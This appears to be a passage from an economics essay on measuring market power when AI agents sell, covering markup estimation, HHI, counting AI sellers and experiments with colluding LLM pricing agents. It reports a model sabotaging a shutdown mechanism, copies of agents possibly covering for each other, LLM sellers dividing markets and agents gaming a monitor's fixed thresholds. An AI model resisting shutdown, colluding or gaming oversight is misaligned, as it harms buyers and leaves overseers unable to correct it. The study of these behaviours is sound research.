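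With these firms restored, the average still reaches about the same level in 2016, but finance and insurance account for almost all of the increase. In the data, the interest a bank earns counts as sales, but the interest it pays usually doesn't count as a cost of goods sold. Measured this way, the markup of Fannie Mae, a mortgage-finance company, rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without the financial sector, the average rose from just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

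The original team replied that outliers in the pharmaceutical industry drove these results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the entire industry and found much the same pattern. That seems to answer the objection, which leaves 1.61 as a poor description of the whole economy. Two of the original findings still hold in the larger sample. Sales moved towards firms with high markups, and the highest markups rose, though only by about half as much. But markups within existing firms fell on average.

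A third objection concerns the elasticity. *Rising Markups or Changing Technology?* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle, 2026) uses annual records of more than 50,000 American manufacturing plants, with materials as the flexible input. The estimated average markup rose by 24% between 1977 and 2007 with one elasticity for each broad industry and period, but by only 6% with narrower industries. In a more flexible model, where elasticities can also differ between plants, using narrow industries and re-estimating the technology every year changed the result from a 36% rise to a 10% fall. Broad industries combine very different kinds of production, such as semiconductors and communications equipment, so an analyst who gives them all one elasticity will mistake some of the differences in production for differences in markups.

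Demand-based studies do not settle the disagreement. Fernald and colleagues cite one that found falling markups for cars between 1980 and 2018, and another that found rising markups across more than 100 categories of consumer products between 2006 and 2019. Miller, in *Rising Market Power*, also draws on studies of cement, steel, wholesaling and airlines, but these industries are well suited to modelling, and the rest of the economy may not resemble them. Baker and Scott Morton still argue that American market power has grown, because several methods with different weaknesses suggest that it has. That is a reasonable argument for some increase, but it gives little support to any particular estimate of its size.

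### What is left over

Fernald and colleagues (including Traina, a party to the dispute) describe the markup as a residual. The analyst observes the revenue share, estimates the elasticity and attributes any gap between them to the markup. If the accounts misstate the share, the estimated elasticity is wrong, or the input is not really flexible, the error becomes part of the estimated markup.

One check is to repeat the calculation with another input. A firm has only one markup, so every flexible input should give the same estimate. The review cites work by Devesh Raval on American manufacturing between 1970 and 2010, in which the estimated markup rose by about 90% using labour and fell by about 50% using materials. The two results cannot both be right, and sampling error is far too small to explain the gap.

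Technology is a likely cause. Mert Demirer found that American manufacturing markups rose from 1.30 to 1.50 between 1961 and 2018 under a standard model. When he allowed for technical progress that makes labour in particular more productive, they rose only from 1.25 to 1.30. Standard models allow for little of this kind of change. In the main specification of De Loecker and colleagues, the estimated elasticities explain about 4% of the variation in revenue shares, and the other 96% is counted as variation in markups.

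### An illustration with automation

The firm that answers enquiries illustrates, with invented numbers, what this could mean for AI. Labour has an elasticity of 0.30 and a revenue share of 0.25, so the markup is 1.2. The firm then adopts AI agents that take over half the work, and both figures halve, to 0.15 and 0.125. A 1% increase in staff hours now costs $7.50 and lets the firm handle 1.5 more enquiries. The marginal cost is still $5 and the price is still $6, so the true markup remains 1.2.

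An analyst who keeps the old elasticity of 0.30 will divide it by the new share of 0.125 and report a markup of 2.4. The firm would appear to charge 140% above marginal cost instead of 20%, even though its prices have not changed.

The error can also make the markup look too low. Suppose the firm used to spend 5% of its revenue on computing, with an elasticity of 0.06, and both figures triple when it adopts AI. An analyst who measures the markup through computing and keeps the old elasticity will divide 0.06 by 0.15 and report a markup of 0.4. Anyone who calculated both markup estimates would at least know that something was wrong.

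Updating the elasticity solves the problem only if the update is quick. Foster and colleagues, following De Loecker and colleagues, estimate each year's elasticity from five years of data, including the two years that follow it. If such an estimate is roughly the average over the five years, the analyst will report a markup of 0.96 in the year before the firm adopts AI, 1.68 in the year it does so and 1.44 in the year after. The estimate then returns to 1.2, which was the true markup throughout. Because the method needs two years of later data, the analyst would also see this false rise two years late.

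The best empirical evidence for this mechanism comes from an earlier wave of technology. Foster and colleagues looked at each plant's use of capital and computing, its relative size and how far its owner had diversified beyond manufacturing. Together these factors account for 43% to 73% of the widening gap between their coarse and detailed markup estimates. This is a correlation, and the data end in 2014, well before AI agents. But it suggests that the error is largest where technology is changing fastest, which is where analysts would most want to use markups to gauge the power of AI agents. A sudden rise in measured markups among firms that adopt AI would therefore be weak evidence of market power unless the analyst had also measured how their production had changed.

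The markup estimate also depends on where the firm records its AI spending. If a subscription to an AI service replaces wages and the accountant books both as costs of goods sold, the combined share stays at 0.25 and the combined elasticity might stay near 0.30. If the accountant books the subscription as administration, the measured share falls by half, and the dispute between Traina and De Loecker over whether to count administrative expenses applies here too.

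### When the data contain only revenue

An output elasticity concerns physical output, such as the number of enquiries answered. Most datasets record only revenue, so researchers often substitute revenue, usually after adjusting it for average industry prices. This can make the result meaningless.

Before the firm adopts AI, adding 1% to its staff hours lets it answer 0.30% more enquiries, but it has to cut its price slightly to attract them. A firm that maximises profit keeps hiring until the extra revenue just covers the extra cost. The extra hours cost $15, so revenue also rises by $15, or 0.25%. An analyst who uses revenue as output therefore finds an elasticity of 0.25, divides it by staff's 0.25 share of revenue and reports a markup of 1. The analyst would report 1 even if the true markup were 3. Kasahara and Sugita (2020), in *Nonparametric Identification of Production Function, Total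 Factor Productivity, and Markup from Revenue Data*, set out this argument in general form and credit it to Steve Bond and colleagues.

Published estimates differ from 1 because researchers add assumptions and controls, or because their models fit imperfectly. De Loecker and colleagues, for example, use market shares to account for price differences, which brings back some of the questions about competition that the production approach was meant to avoid.

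Van Dijcke (2024), in *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions*, proved more generally that when firms charge different prices and the data contain only revenue, no amount of such data can recover the production function, which relates inputs to output, or the firm's productivity under the usual assumptions. Of the common remedies, only restrictions on demand can work.

*Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function* (Chow, Kasahara and Sugita, 2026) supplies such restrictions and recovers markups from revenue. It assumes monopolistic competition, in which each firm has some control over its own price but takes conditions in the wider market as given. Its main result determines markups only up to a common factor, so one can learn that a firm's markup is 10% higher than its rival's, but not whether the two are 1.1 and 1.0 or 2.2 and 2.0.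 To get the levels, the paper also assumes that at some point a small equal percentage increase in all inputs would raise output by the same percentage.

Chow and colleagues estimated that market power in Chile's three largest manufacturing industries cost the equivalent of 3% to 6% of revenue in 1996. But their main assumption is that sellers take the market as given. This rules out one of the most worrying cases for AI sellers, in which a handful of agents watch and respond to each other's prices.

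Measuring output in physical quantities would avoid much of this trouble, and it can change the estimates. Fernald and colleagues report a study of French manufacturers in which markups estimated from revenue and from quantities had a correlation of only 0.3, although simulations had suggested that revenue data would do much better. AI services may be easier to count than many older services because developers and deployers can log tasks and computing use, but task counts are useful only if the tasks are comparable.

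### High markups without high profits

Even a correct markup can be high without any profit behind it, as with the developer that spends $1 billion on training a model. Profit depends on all costs, including a normal return to investors. The link between the two is returns to scale, the percentage by which output rises when a firm increases all its inputs by 1%. For a firm that minimises its costs, this equals average cost divided by marginal cost. Dividing it by the markup cancels the marginal cost and leaves average cost divided by price, which is the part of revenue that goes on costs. Therefore

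returns to scale / markup = 1 − profit share

The enquiry firm has a markup of 1.2. If its returns to scale are 1, its costs are 83% of revenue and its profit is the other 17%, or $1,000 a day. If it also pays a fixed $1,000 a day for premises and software, its average cost is $6 per enquiry and its returns to scale are 1.2, so it makes no profit.

Automation can raise the true markup without raising profit. Suppose the firm with $1,000 of fixed costs buys an AI system that adds $2,000 a day to those costs but lowers its marginal cost from $5 to $3. If competition keeps the price at $6, the markup and returns to scale both rise to 2, and profit stays at zero. A measured markup of 2 would be accurate, but it would not show that the firm had gained anything at its customers' expense.

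The identity is also a useful check on the American estimates. De Loecker and colleagues found that average profits rose from about 1% of sales in 1980 to 8% in 2016. Given their average markups, the identity implies that returns to scale rose from roughly 1.20 to 1.48. If returns to scale had stayed at 1.20, the 2016 markup of 1.61 would have meant profits of about 26% of sales. So either firms' fixed costs became much more important, or the markup figures are too high. De Loecker and colleagues do find that overhead grew, from 15% to 21% of total costs, and argue that markups grew more than was needed to cover it. The rise in profits is better evidence of market power than the rise in markups alone, but it is much smaller.

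### Power over staff and suppliers

A firm can also have power as a buyer. If it is a town's main employer or a supplier's main customer, it can pay less than its purchases are worth to it. This gap is called a markdown, and it can be expressed as the revenue that the last unit of an input brings in, divided by the price the firm pays for that unit.

It is easy to confuse the two kinds of power when using the production approach. Suppose the enquiry firm is now the only large employer in its town and has to raise everyone's wages by 0.2% to hire 1% more hours. The extra hours cost $15, as before, but the pay rise for existing staff costs another $3. The firm spends $18 to answer three more enquiries, so its marginal cost is $6, which equals its price, and it has no markup. But the extra hours bring in $18 and the people who work them receive $15, a markdown of 1.2.

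The accounts are the same as in the first example. Labour's share is 0.25 and its elasticity is 0.30, so the usual formula still gives 1.2, but this time the figure measures power over staff rather than customers. When a firm has both kinds of power, the formula gives the markup multiplied by the markdown.

Economists separate the markup from the markdown by using a second input, such as electricity, whose price the firm can't influence. That input gives the markup alone, and dividing the labour figure by it gives the markdown. But this method treats every difference between inputs as buyer power, and Raval's results show that large differences can arise for other reasons. In the automation example, the outdated elasticities gave 2.4 for labour and 0.4 for computing. An analyst who divided the first by the second would conclude that staff were worth six times their pay.

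Buyer power matters for AI agents because they also hire and buy. Take the bakery that sells half its output to a shop run by an AI agent. Suppose the agent uses the bakery's dependence to cut the price it pays for a loaf from $3 to $2.50, but keeps the shelf price at $4. If the loaf is the shop's only marginal cost, the shop's markup rises from 1.33 to 1.6. Shoppers pay no more, so an authority that looked only at the prices they pay would find no harm. To detect the harm to the bakery, it would have to ask the bakery what other customers pay for the same loaf and how long the bakery could last without the shop.

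## Whose share is it when an AI agent does the selling?

Working out a share, a margin or a markup requires first deciding who the seller is. This was obvious for the drinks sellers and the enquiry firm, but when an AI agent runs a shop, there are at least four candidates: the running copy of the model, the model itself, the deployer and the developer. A model is a trained program, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. All its running copies use the same weights, but each has its own instructions and memory.

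In a hypothetical town, 20 shops have different owners, and each makes 5% of the town's sales. Copies of one model run 14 of the shops, and a different model runs each of the other six. If each shop counts as a seller, the HHI is 20 × 5², or 500 points, well below the American threshold for moderate concentration. If each model counts as a seller instead, one seller has 70% of the market and the HHI is 70² + 6 × 5², or 5,050.

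Other ways of counting widen the range of results further. Suppose each shop starts a fresh copy of its model for each of its ten daily customers, who all spend the same amount. Suppose also that one developer trained four of the seven models, including the most popular, and that three other developers trained one each.

| Who counts as the seller | Number of sellers | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
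| Running copy | 200 | 0.5% | 50 |
| Deployer | 20 | 5% | 500 |
| Model | 7 | 70% | 5,050 |
| Developer | 4 | 85% | 7,300 |

The customers, prices and stock are the same in every row. Yet if the elasticity of demand is 2, Cournot's formula predicts an average margin of 2.5% of the price when shares are counted by deployer and about 25% when they are counted by model.

Each copy of an agent shouldn't get its own market share, because ten copies that sell one shop's stock at that shop's prices don't compete with each other, any more than ten cashiers do. In law and accounting, the natural choice is to assign the share to the deployer, which owns the stock, keeps the profit and can replace the agent. This is also the right choice for measuring market power as long as each agent does what its own deployer wants. Assigning the share to the model is worth considering only if the 14 copies have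 something in common that affects how hard they compete.

### Telling AI agents apart

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses the same problem in liability law. In its example, a householder asks an AI agent to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and many small, short-lived agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in this group has used a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and it is unclear how many separate actors there ever were.

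Arbel and colleagues distinguish between thin and thick identity. Thin identity connects each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity picks out the AI agents themselves, as units with stable, coherent goals. In the town, thin identity is enough to find each shop's owner, but deciding whether the 14 shops are really one seller requires thick identity.

To show why goals matter, they describe twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are content whenever either gets what she wants, they will cover for each other and pass assets back and forth, and the law has to treat them as one. A competition authority could apply the same test, treating shops as rivals if their agents are indifferent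 to each other's profits, and as, in effect, branches of one firm if their agents don't mind which of them makes a sale.

Identical copies need not share goals in this sense. Arbel and colleagues call a goal indexical if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. An agent that aims to make its own shop profitable has an indexical goal, so an exact copy running another shop is a competitor. Deployers will normally give instructions of this kind, so there is good reason to start from 500 and ask for evidence before moving towards 5,050. But an agent's goals also come from its training, which all 14 copies share.

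There is little evidence on whether models treat their copies as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models have a self-interested concern for their copies. That may be right, but a model that resists shutdown less when copies of it survive might still compete with those copies for customers.

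It is also hard to find out what an agent's goals are. Two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and agents from different developers can share a goal. A deployer can replace a shop's model, instructions and memory piece by piece, until it is unclear whether the original agent still exists.

Arbel and colleagues propose avoiding these puzzles with a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would require a digital certificate. The AI in charge could give other agents narrow permissions, for example to spend up to $100. Since the A-corp would pay for its agents' computing power, the AI in charge would have good reason to give broad control only to agents that shared its goals. If it chose badly, the A-corp would run out of money. Over time,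 they argue, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent, even if nobody knew how many AIs were inside.

This would help assign market shares, because every sale would belong to a registered entity with a known owner. But the mechanism only pushes each A-corp towards one set of goals, and two A-corps could still have the same goals. If the 14 shop owners each set up an A-corp and put the same model in charge, the register would list 14 entities whether their managers were rivals or resembled the twins who share everything. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage AIs from creating needless A-corps, but the shop owners would have ordinary reasons for creating theirs.

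The same gap weakens one of their replies to the fear that A-corps would give dangerous AIs more resources. They expect A-corps that profit from trade to act together against one that goes rogue, but this is less likely if most of them run on the same model. They do mention that voters could remedy this by requiring more variety in how developers train their models.

### From 500 to 5,050

One can calculate how much shared goals would matter by extending Cournot's formula. There, a seller holds back to protect the price of its own sales. Suppose an agent also values each dollar of profit at the other 13 shops at λ dollars. Then it protects the price of their sales too, with a weight of λ. If s is its own shop's share and S is the combined share of the other 13, its Lerner index becomes

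L = (s + λS) / e

With an elasticity of 2, L is 0.025 if the agent gives weight only to its own shop (λ = 0) and 0.35 if it gives equal weight to all 14 (λ = 1). A λ of 0.1 would raise L to nearly 0.06, more than double its value at λ = 0.

Averaging L across all the sellers, weighted by their shares, no longer gives the HHI divided by e. It gives the modified HHI divided by e, where

modified HHI = HHI + Σ λ<sub>jk</sub> s<sub>j</sub> s<sub>k</sub>

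The sum covers every pair of different sellers j and k, in both directions, and λ<sub>jk</sub> is the weight that j gives to k's profits. The 14 shops form 14 × 13 = 182 such pairs, each of which adds 25λ points, so the town's modified HHI is 500 + 4,550λ. When λ is about 0.29, it passes 1,800 points, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. It reaches 5,050 only when λ is 1. Counting by model therefore assumes that every agent gives each of the other 13 shops' profits the same weight as its own shop's.

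Agents that don't care about each other could still communicate and agree to limit their sales, as members of a cartel do. While the agreement lasted, 5,050 would describe the town better than 500. But each member could gain by breaking it, as either seller on the drinks street could. Messages between agents therefore don't justify the higher figure without evidence that the agents kept limiting their sales. Experiments on price coordination between AI sellers test for this kind of lasting restraint.

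Copies might also hold back without any contact or concern for each other. Suppose copies of one model run both drinks stalls, and each reasons that the other will bring the same number of cans as it does. Each then compares only equal quantities, and never considers bringing 20 cans against the other's 15. The most profitable equal quantity is 15 each, so the price rises to the monopoly level. Training could have the same effect without such reasoning. If a developer tried each new version in all 14 shops at once and kept the most profitable version, the developer would never see what a single shop could gain by undercutting the rest.

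But similar behaviour is not enough by itself. Two competing copies that each choose their best quantity given the other's will both bring 20 cans, and the price will be the competitive $3. Fourteen shops that charge the same price and raise it together when wholesale costs go up may also just be competing in the same market. A shared developer or brand name is even weaker evidence. A better test would be to change the model in one of the 14 shops and keep its instructions the same. If the copies had been keeping prices up for each other's benefit, the new agent should cut its price and take customers from them. If they had been competing, little should change, unless one model is better at running a shop.

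Even if the copies did act as one seller, an HHI of 5,050 could be a poor forecast. If all 20 shops have the same costs and compete on quantity, the 14 would act as one of seven decision-makers. Sellers with equal costs end up with equal shares in Cournot's model, so the group would cut its sales from 70% of the market to about 14%, and the HHI counted by decision-maker would be about 1,430. With a straight-line demand curve like the one on the drinks street, the group's profit would also fall by about half, because the other six shops would expand. Joint control of 70% of sales is much more profitable when the rivals can't get more stock.

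### Airlines with the same shareholders

Economists developed the modified HHI for firms with overlapping owners. Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop introduced it in 1986 for joint ventures, and Daniel O'Brien and Salop published a version for shareholdings in 2000. If the same funds own two competing airlines, they gain little when one wins customers from the other, while lower fares cost them money at both.

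For shareholders, one calculates the weight that airline A gives to airline B's profits as

λ<sub>AB</sub> = Σ γ<sub>i</sub> β<sub>iB</sub> / Σ γ<sub>i</sub> β<sub>iA</sub>

Here γ<sub>i</sub> is investor i's influence over A, and β<sub>iA</sub> and β<sub>iB</sub> are the fractions of A and B that the investor owns. Suppose two investors each own half of A and have equal influence over it, and one of them also owns 20% of B. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the bottom is 0.5, so λ is 0.2. If A's managers follow their shareholders' interests, they will value a dollar of profit at B as much as 20 cents of profit at A.

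In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) applied the index to American air routes. Common ownership added more than ten times the number of points presumed likely to enhance market power under the 2010 merger guidelines. Comparing changes on the same routes over time, they estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3% to 7%. They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large asset manager, which increased the common ownership of some airlines for reasons that had little to do with air fares. That test suggested that common ownership raised fares by 10% to 12% in all, and that the purchase itself added about half a percent.

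Azar and colleagues argue that this does not require shareholders to tell managers to compete less. If the largest shareholders never demand tougher competition, managers can avoid the effort of competing hard. Critics doubted that the incentives of a fund with small stakes in thousands of companies would influence the people who set fares. They also objected that the index contains market shares, which depend on prices, so a correlation between the index and fares doesn't show that common ownership raised fares. The same problem arises in the town, since the 14 shops' share would change if they began to act together.

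One of the original researchers has since accepted much of the second criticism. In *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar and Vives (2025) call it conceptually problematic to ask how prices respond to the HHI or its modified version, and they study the weights, λ, instead. They still find that fares rose when airlines shared more owners with each other, but also that fares fell when airlines shared more owners with firms in other industries. They attribute the fall to the fact that other industries gain when one industry expands, so an investor with holdings across the economy has less reason to want high fares. Overall, the holdings of the three largest asset managers were associated with lower fares.

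These studies support measuring the weights directly, which may be easier for AI agents than for airlines. Azar and Vives have to infer λ from shareholdings and a theory of who controls a company. A researcher can put an agent in a simulated shop, vary whether a copy of it runs the shop next door, and see whether it gives up profit to benefit that copy. The agent might behave differently in a real shop, though. The weights should also cover copies outside the market. If the same model also ran the town's restaurants, shop agents that cared about all their copies might keep food prices low to benefit the copies there, even though one AI would run more of the town's business.

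### Which share does a developer have?

Analysts already calculate market shares for AI developers, where it is usually clear who the seller is but not what to count. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines four options: turnover, downloads, web traffic and tokens (the small chunks of text in which developers measure and bill the use of a model). People use models in so many ways that comparable data covering the whole market are difficult to get.

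The choice matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites figures from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that put open models at 20% of tokens but only 4% of revenue. Closed models, which customers can use only as a service, therefore earned about six times as much per token.

Token shares also depend on where one measures them. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to many models. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, their share had been about 11% in April, but the firm warns against treating one gateway as the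 whole market. A gateway attracts customers who like to switch between models, so its data probably overstate how easily the average customer would switch.

Among consumers, by contrast, the leading closed models appear to be gaining share. *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, estimates that the combined share of usage held by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from about 85% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Even if the three split that 91% equally, the HHI would be at least 2,760. Closed models can therefore dominate consumer chat while open ones gain among software companies.

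Download counts have the widest coverage but are the least informative about use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calculated the HHI by model, developer and country for 851,000 open models, and found that the share of American companies such as Google and Meta fell steeply while Chinese and unaffiliated developers gained. But someone might download a model and never run it, or download it once and use it to answer billions of requests, as Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. In *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026), Lambert, who maintains a dashboard of such data, calls all existing measures of open-model adoption incredibly imprecise.

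Thomas concludes that without reliable market shares, defining the market, measuring shares and assessing market power merge into a single analysis of competition, based on effects rather than market structure. This fits the Landes and Posner formula, in which a share means little without the elasticities. But the effects are also hard to observe, and Thomas calls for more empirical work, especially surveys.

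### Will a few developers take the market?

The best evidence of competition between developers comes from prices and entry. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers rose from 9 to 47. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight, and a model typically remained the best at its price for only a few months.

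Falling prices don't rule out market power, because costs have fallen too. If costs fall faster than prices, the Lerner index rises, as it did on the drinks street. Cheaper tokens also don't always make a task cheaper. The OECD notes that AI agents use far more tokens per task, and a customer who needs ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price pays twice as much.

Concentration is much higher among the developers' suppliers. The OECD cites 2023 estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for AI, and that three companies had 74% of cloud computing. Those shares imply an HHI of at least 8,100 for the chips and about 1,800 for cloud computing.

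Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why the developers' market might become more concentrated. Training a model is a large fixed cost, which a developer with more customers can spread over more of them, and one model can serve many kinds of customer. A leader might also get so far ahead that the market tips towards it, and companies that own both models and the services around them can favour their own products. But they also describe how quickly a lead can disappear. In September 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had surpassed the original version, and price competition was fierce enough to seem close to Bertrand's model.

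In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the tendency to concentrate is weaker than it looks. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. They observe that each further improvement at the frontier takes a disproportionate amount of computing, while better methods keep making existing abilities cheaper to reproduce. A rival can therefore match the best model about six months later for a fraction of the cost, so high training costs need not create a natural monopoly. They also argue that a large user base and its data matter less than they did, because developers now improve models mainly by letting them practise on problems with checkable answers. They think a little market power may even be useful because it rewards innovation.

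Mozilla's figures support the argument about imitation. Open models trail closed ones by roughly four months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. That lag hardly matters for stocking a shop, but it could be decisive in financial trading or computer security, where a slightly better agent may win most of the time. The consumer figures also suggest that matching a model is easier than winning its users. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, where the OECD sees some of the greatest risks. By their argument, a lasting monopoly in models is unlikely as long as imitators can still buy computing power.

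### Does a developer's share measure the AI's power?

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin profit margins but are still immensely powerful. If that is possible, a low margin is weak evidence that a developer lacks power, and even weaker evidence that its AI does. A developer's share of turnover or tokens measures how much deployers buy from it. If most of those tokens are used to translate documents and answer homework questions, a developer could have 70% of the market without its AI deciding anything important.

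A developer's share can also be far smaller than its model's. Suppose the owners of the 14 shops downloaded an open-weight model for free. The developer earns nothing from them, so its share by turnover is zero, but copies of its model still make 70% of the town's sales. The developer can't withdraw or alter those copies. If they turned out to share a goal, only the 14 owners could intervene, each in their own shop.

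With a closed model, the developer could change all 14 agents' behavior in a single update, perhaps making them slower to cut prices. It would have this power over 70% of the town's sales even if the agents were competing hard today, so 5,050 would be a fair warning about the developer. The AI itself would have little power if the developer could correct it at will. Korinek and Vipra expect concentration among the developers of far more capable systems to bring unprecedented power to whoever controls those systems. A developer's share is a reasonable guide to that danger as long as the developer is in control.

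A developer's share of the work that agents do can measure the AI's own power only if the AI makes the decisions rather than advising on them, and its copies pursue a common aim that their deployers did not give them. The deployers must also be unable to overrule or replace it at a tolerable cost, and the developer must be unable to correct it. Developers imitate each other's models quickly, so a nearly equal replacement is usually available within months, but a shop owner also needs staff who still know how to run the business during the change. If all these conditions held, the share would roughly show how much business a single AI controlled. It could even be too low, because agents from different developers can work together, as they do in the story of the slow internet connection.

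## What have these measures shown about AI sellers in simulated markets?

Real sellers' marginal costs and competitive prices are hard to establish, so researchers use simulated markets to test whether AI agents keep prices up. They set the costs and demand themselves, so they can calculate the competitive benchmark and compare the agents' prices with it. The sellers are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A program shows the model its past results and notes it wrote earlier, and the model replies with its next price or quantity.

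### Two sellers divide two products

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model sell the same two products for 50 rounds. The first seller could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the second had the opposite costs. Each could make up to 100 units a round. The sellers competed on quantity, as in Cournot's model, and the price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for each unit of it on sale. They could not communicate, and they were told to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

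In the competitive benchmark, each seller brings to market about 47 units of the product it can produce more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each seller makes about $1,444 a round. If each seller sells only its cheaper-to-produce product, its most profitable quantity is 60 units. The price then rises to $70, and each seller's profit rises to $1,800 a round.

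Either seller could cheat on this arrangement by also bringing 20 units of its rival's product, which would make it an extra $200 that round. But if the rival responded by competing in both products from then on, the cheating seller would lose about $356 in every later round.

In a run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as representative, the sellers divided the products completely, and the HHI reached 10,000 points for each one. Consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what they pay, was about 73% of its competitive level. That corresponds to a price of about $69, close to the monopoly price. The sellers also colluded in a run where their costs differed by only $1. Many of the six models in the study divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm buyers.

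Division and high prices are therefore separate, and the HHI measures only division. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with other models, reports that the sellers in Lin's original runs often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. We can calculate what the measures would show in that case.

| Outcome | Price | HHI in each product | HHI for both products together | Average Lerner index |
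|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $63.33 | 5,372 | 5,000 | 0.31 |
| Complete division at the monopoly price | $70.00 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.43 |
| 80 units of one product and 5 of the other | $57.50 | 8,893 | 5,000 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the sellers have almost completely divided the products among themselves, but they bring so many units to market that the price is nearly $6 below the competitive benchmark. Buyers do better than they would under competition, and sellers earn slightly less. Someone who looked only at the HHI for each product would conclude that the market was close to a monopoly.

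Treating the two products as a single market would be the opposite mistake. Each seller supplies half of all the units in every row, so the combined HHI is always 50² + 50², or 5,000, under both competition and complete division. If the products differed in size, the combined HHI would reflect division slightly. With product A three times as large as product B, complete division would give 75² + 25², or 6,250.

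In the simulation, sales of A don't affect the price of B, so calculating a separate figure for each is right. Real sellers could divide customers by town, time of day or type of goods, and an authority would have to guess which of these to examine. Two AI agents might also settle on a division that no human would think to check.

### Concentration above the benchmark

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three newer models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each competed against a copy of itself and against each of the others. The researchers did 90 runs under each of three regimes. In the first, the sellers had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, a monitoring program responded to suspicious sales patterns with warnings, then with fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit.

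The study's measure is the percentage by which the HHI exceeds its competitive benchmark. This is better than the raw HHI, because the sellers' different costs would raise the index to 5,372 even without collusion. On average, the HHI was 49% above the benchmark without rules, 42% above it with the written ban and 18% above it with fines. The study's profit figures fit the costs and demand in Lin's experiment, so these percentages correspond to roughly 8,000, 7,600 and 6,300 points.

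The written ban made little difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues classify a run as severe collusion when the HHI or the sellers' specialisation is far above the benchmark. Half the runs without rules met this definition, compared with 44% of runs with the ban and 6% of runs with fines. Pairs of different models divided the products about as much as pairs of the same model.

The effect of the fines is harder to interpret, because the HHI was both a target of the monitoring program and a measure of its success. A high HHI could trigger a case, and the program gave sellers no relief until the index fell to 6,500. A seller could therefore escape the fines by bringing more of its second product to market, whether or not this lowered the price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

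Their profit figures also suggest that the sellers gained little from dividing the market. In an average run without rules, the two sellers together made as much as they would in about 28 rounds at the competitive level. If every run lasted 25 rounds or more, as at least some did, profits were at most about 11% above that level, whereas complete division at the monopoly price would have raised them by 25%. An HHI of 8,000 points in this market is good evidence that the sellers specialised, but weak evidence that buyers overpaid.

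### Higher prices at the same HHI

Sellers can also raise prices together without changing the HHI, as on the drinks street. Most experiments on AI pricing use a market that the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020. Two sellers offer similar products, such as two brands of the same drink, and each has a marginal cost of $1. A seller that cuts its price wins some, but not all, of its rival's customers, and more people buy neither product as prices rise.

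The competitive benchmark is a price of about $1.47. At that price, each seller supplies 47 of 100 potential customers and makes about $22 a round. If the two sellers acted as one monopolist, they would both charge about $1.92, and each would supply 36 customers and make about $34 a round.

The Lerner index is (1.47 − 1) / 1.47, or 0.32, at the competitive price and 0.48 at the monopoly price. The HHI is 5,000 at both prices, because the sellers sell less in total at the monopoly price but still have equal shares.

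The HHI can even move in the wrong direction. If one seller broke the arrangement and cut its price to about $1.66, its most profitable response to a rival charging $1.92, it would supply 62 customers and its rival 22. The HHI would rise to about 6,200 as competition returned. Or suppose that customers who buy neither brand all go to a third seller, which an economist counts as part of the market. If the first two sellers raised their prices from the competitive level to the monopoly level, they would drive customers to the third, and the HHI would fall from about 4,480 to 3,390.

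In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) placed two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 in this market for 300 rounds. The experiment builds on one that Sara Fish and colleagues ran with GPT-4, and uses their two sets of instructions. Under both, the agent should maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The cautious set also rules out actions that undermine profitability. The aggressive set allows risky pricing and includes a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales.

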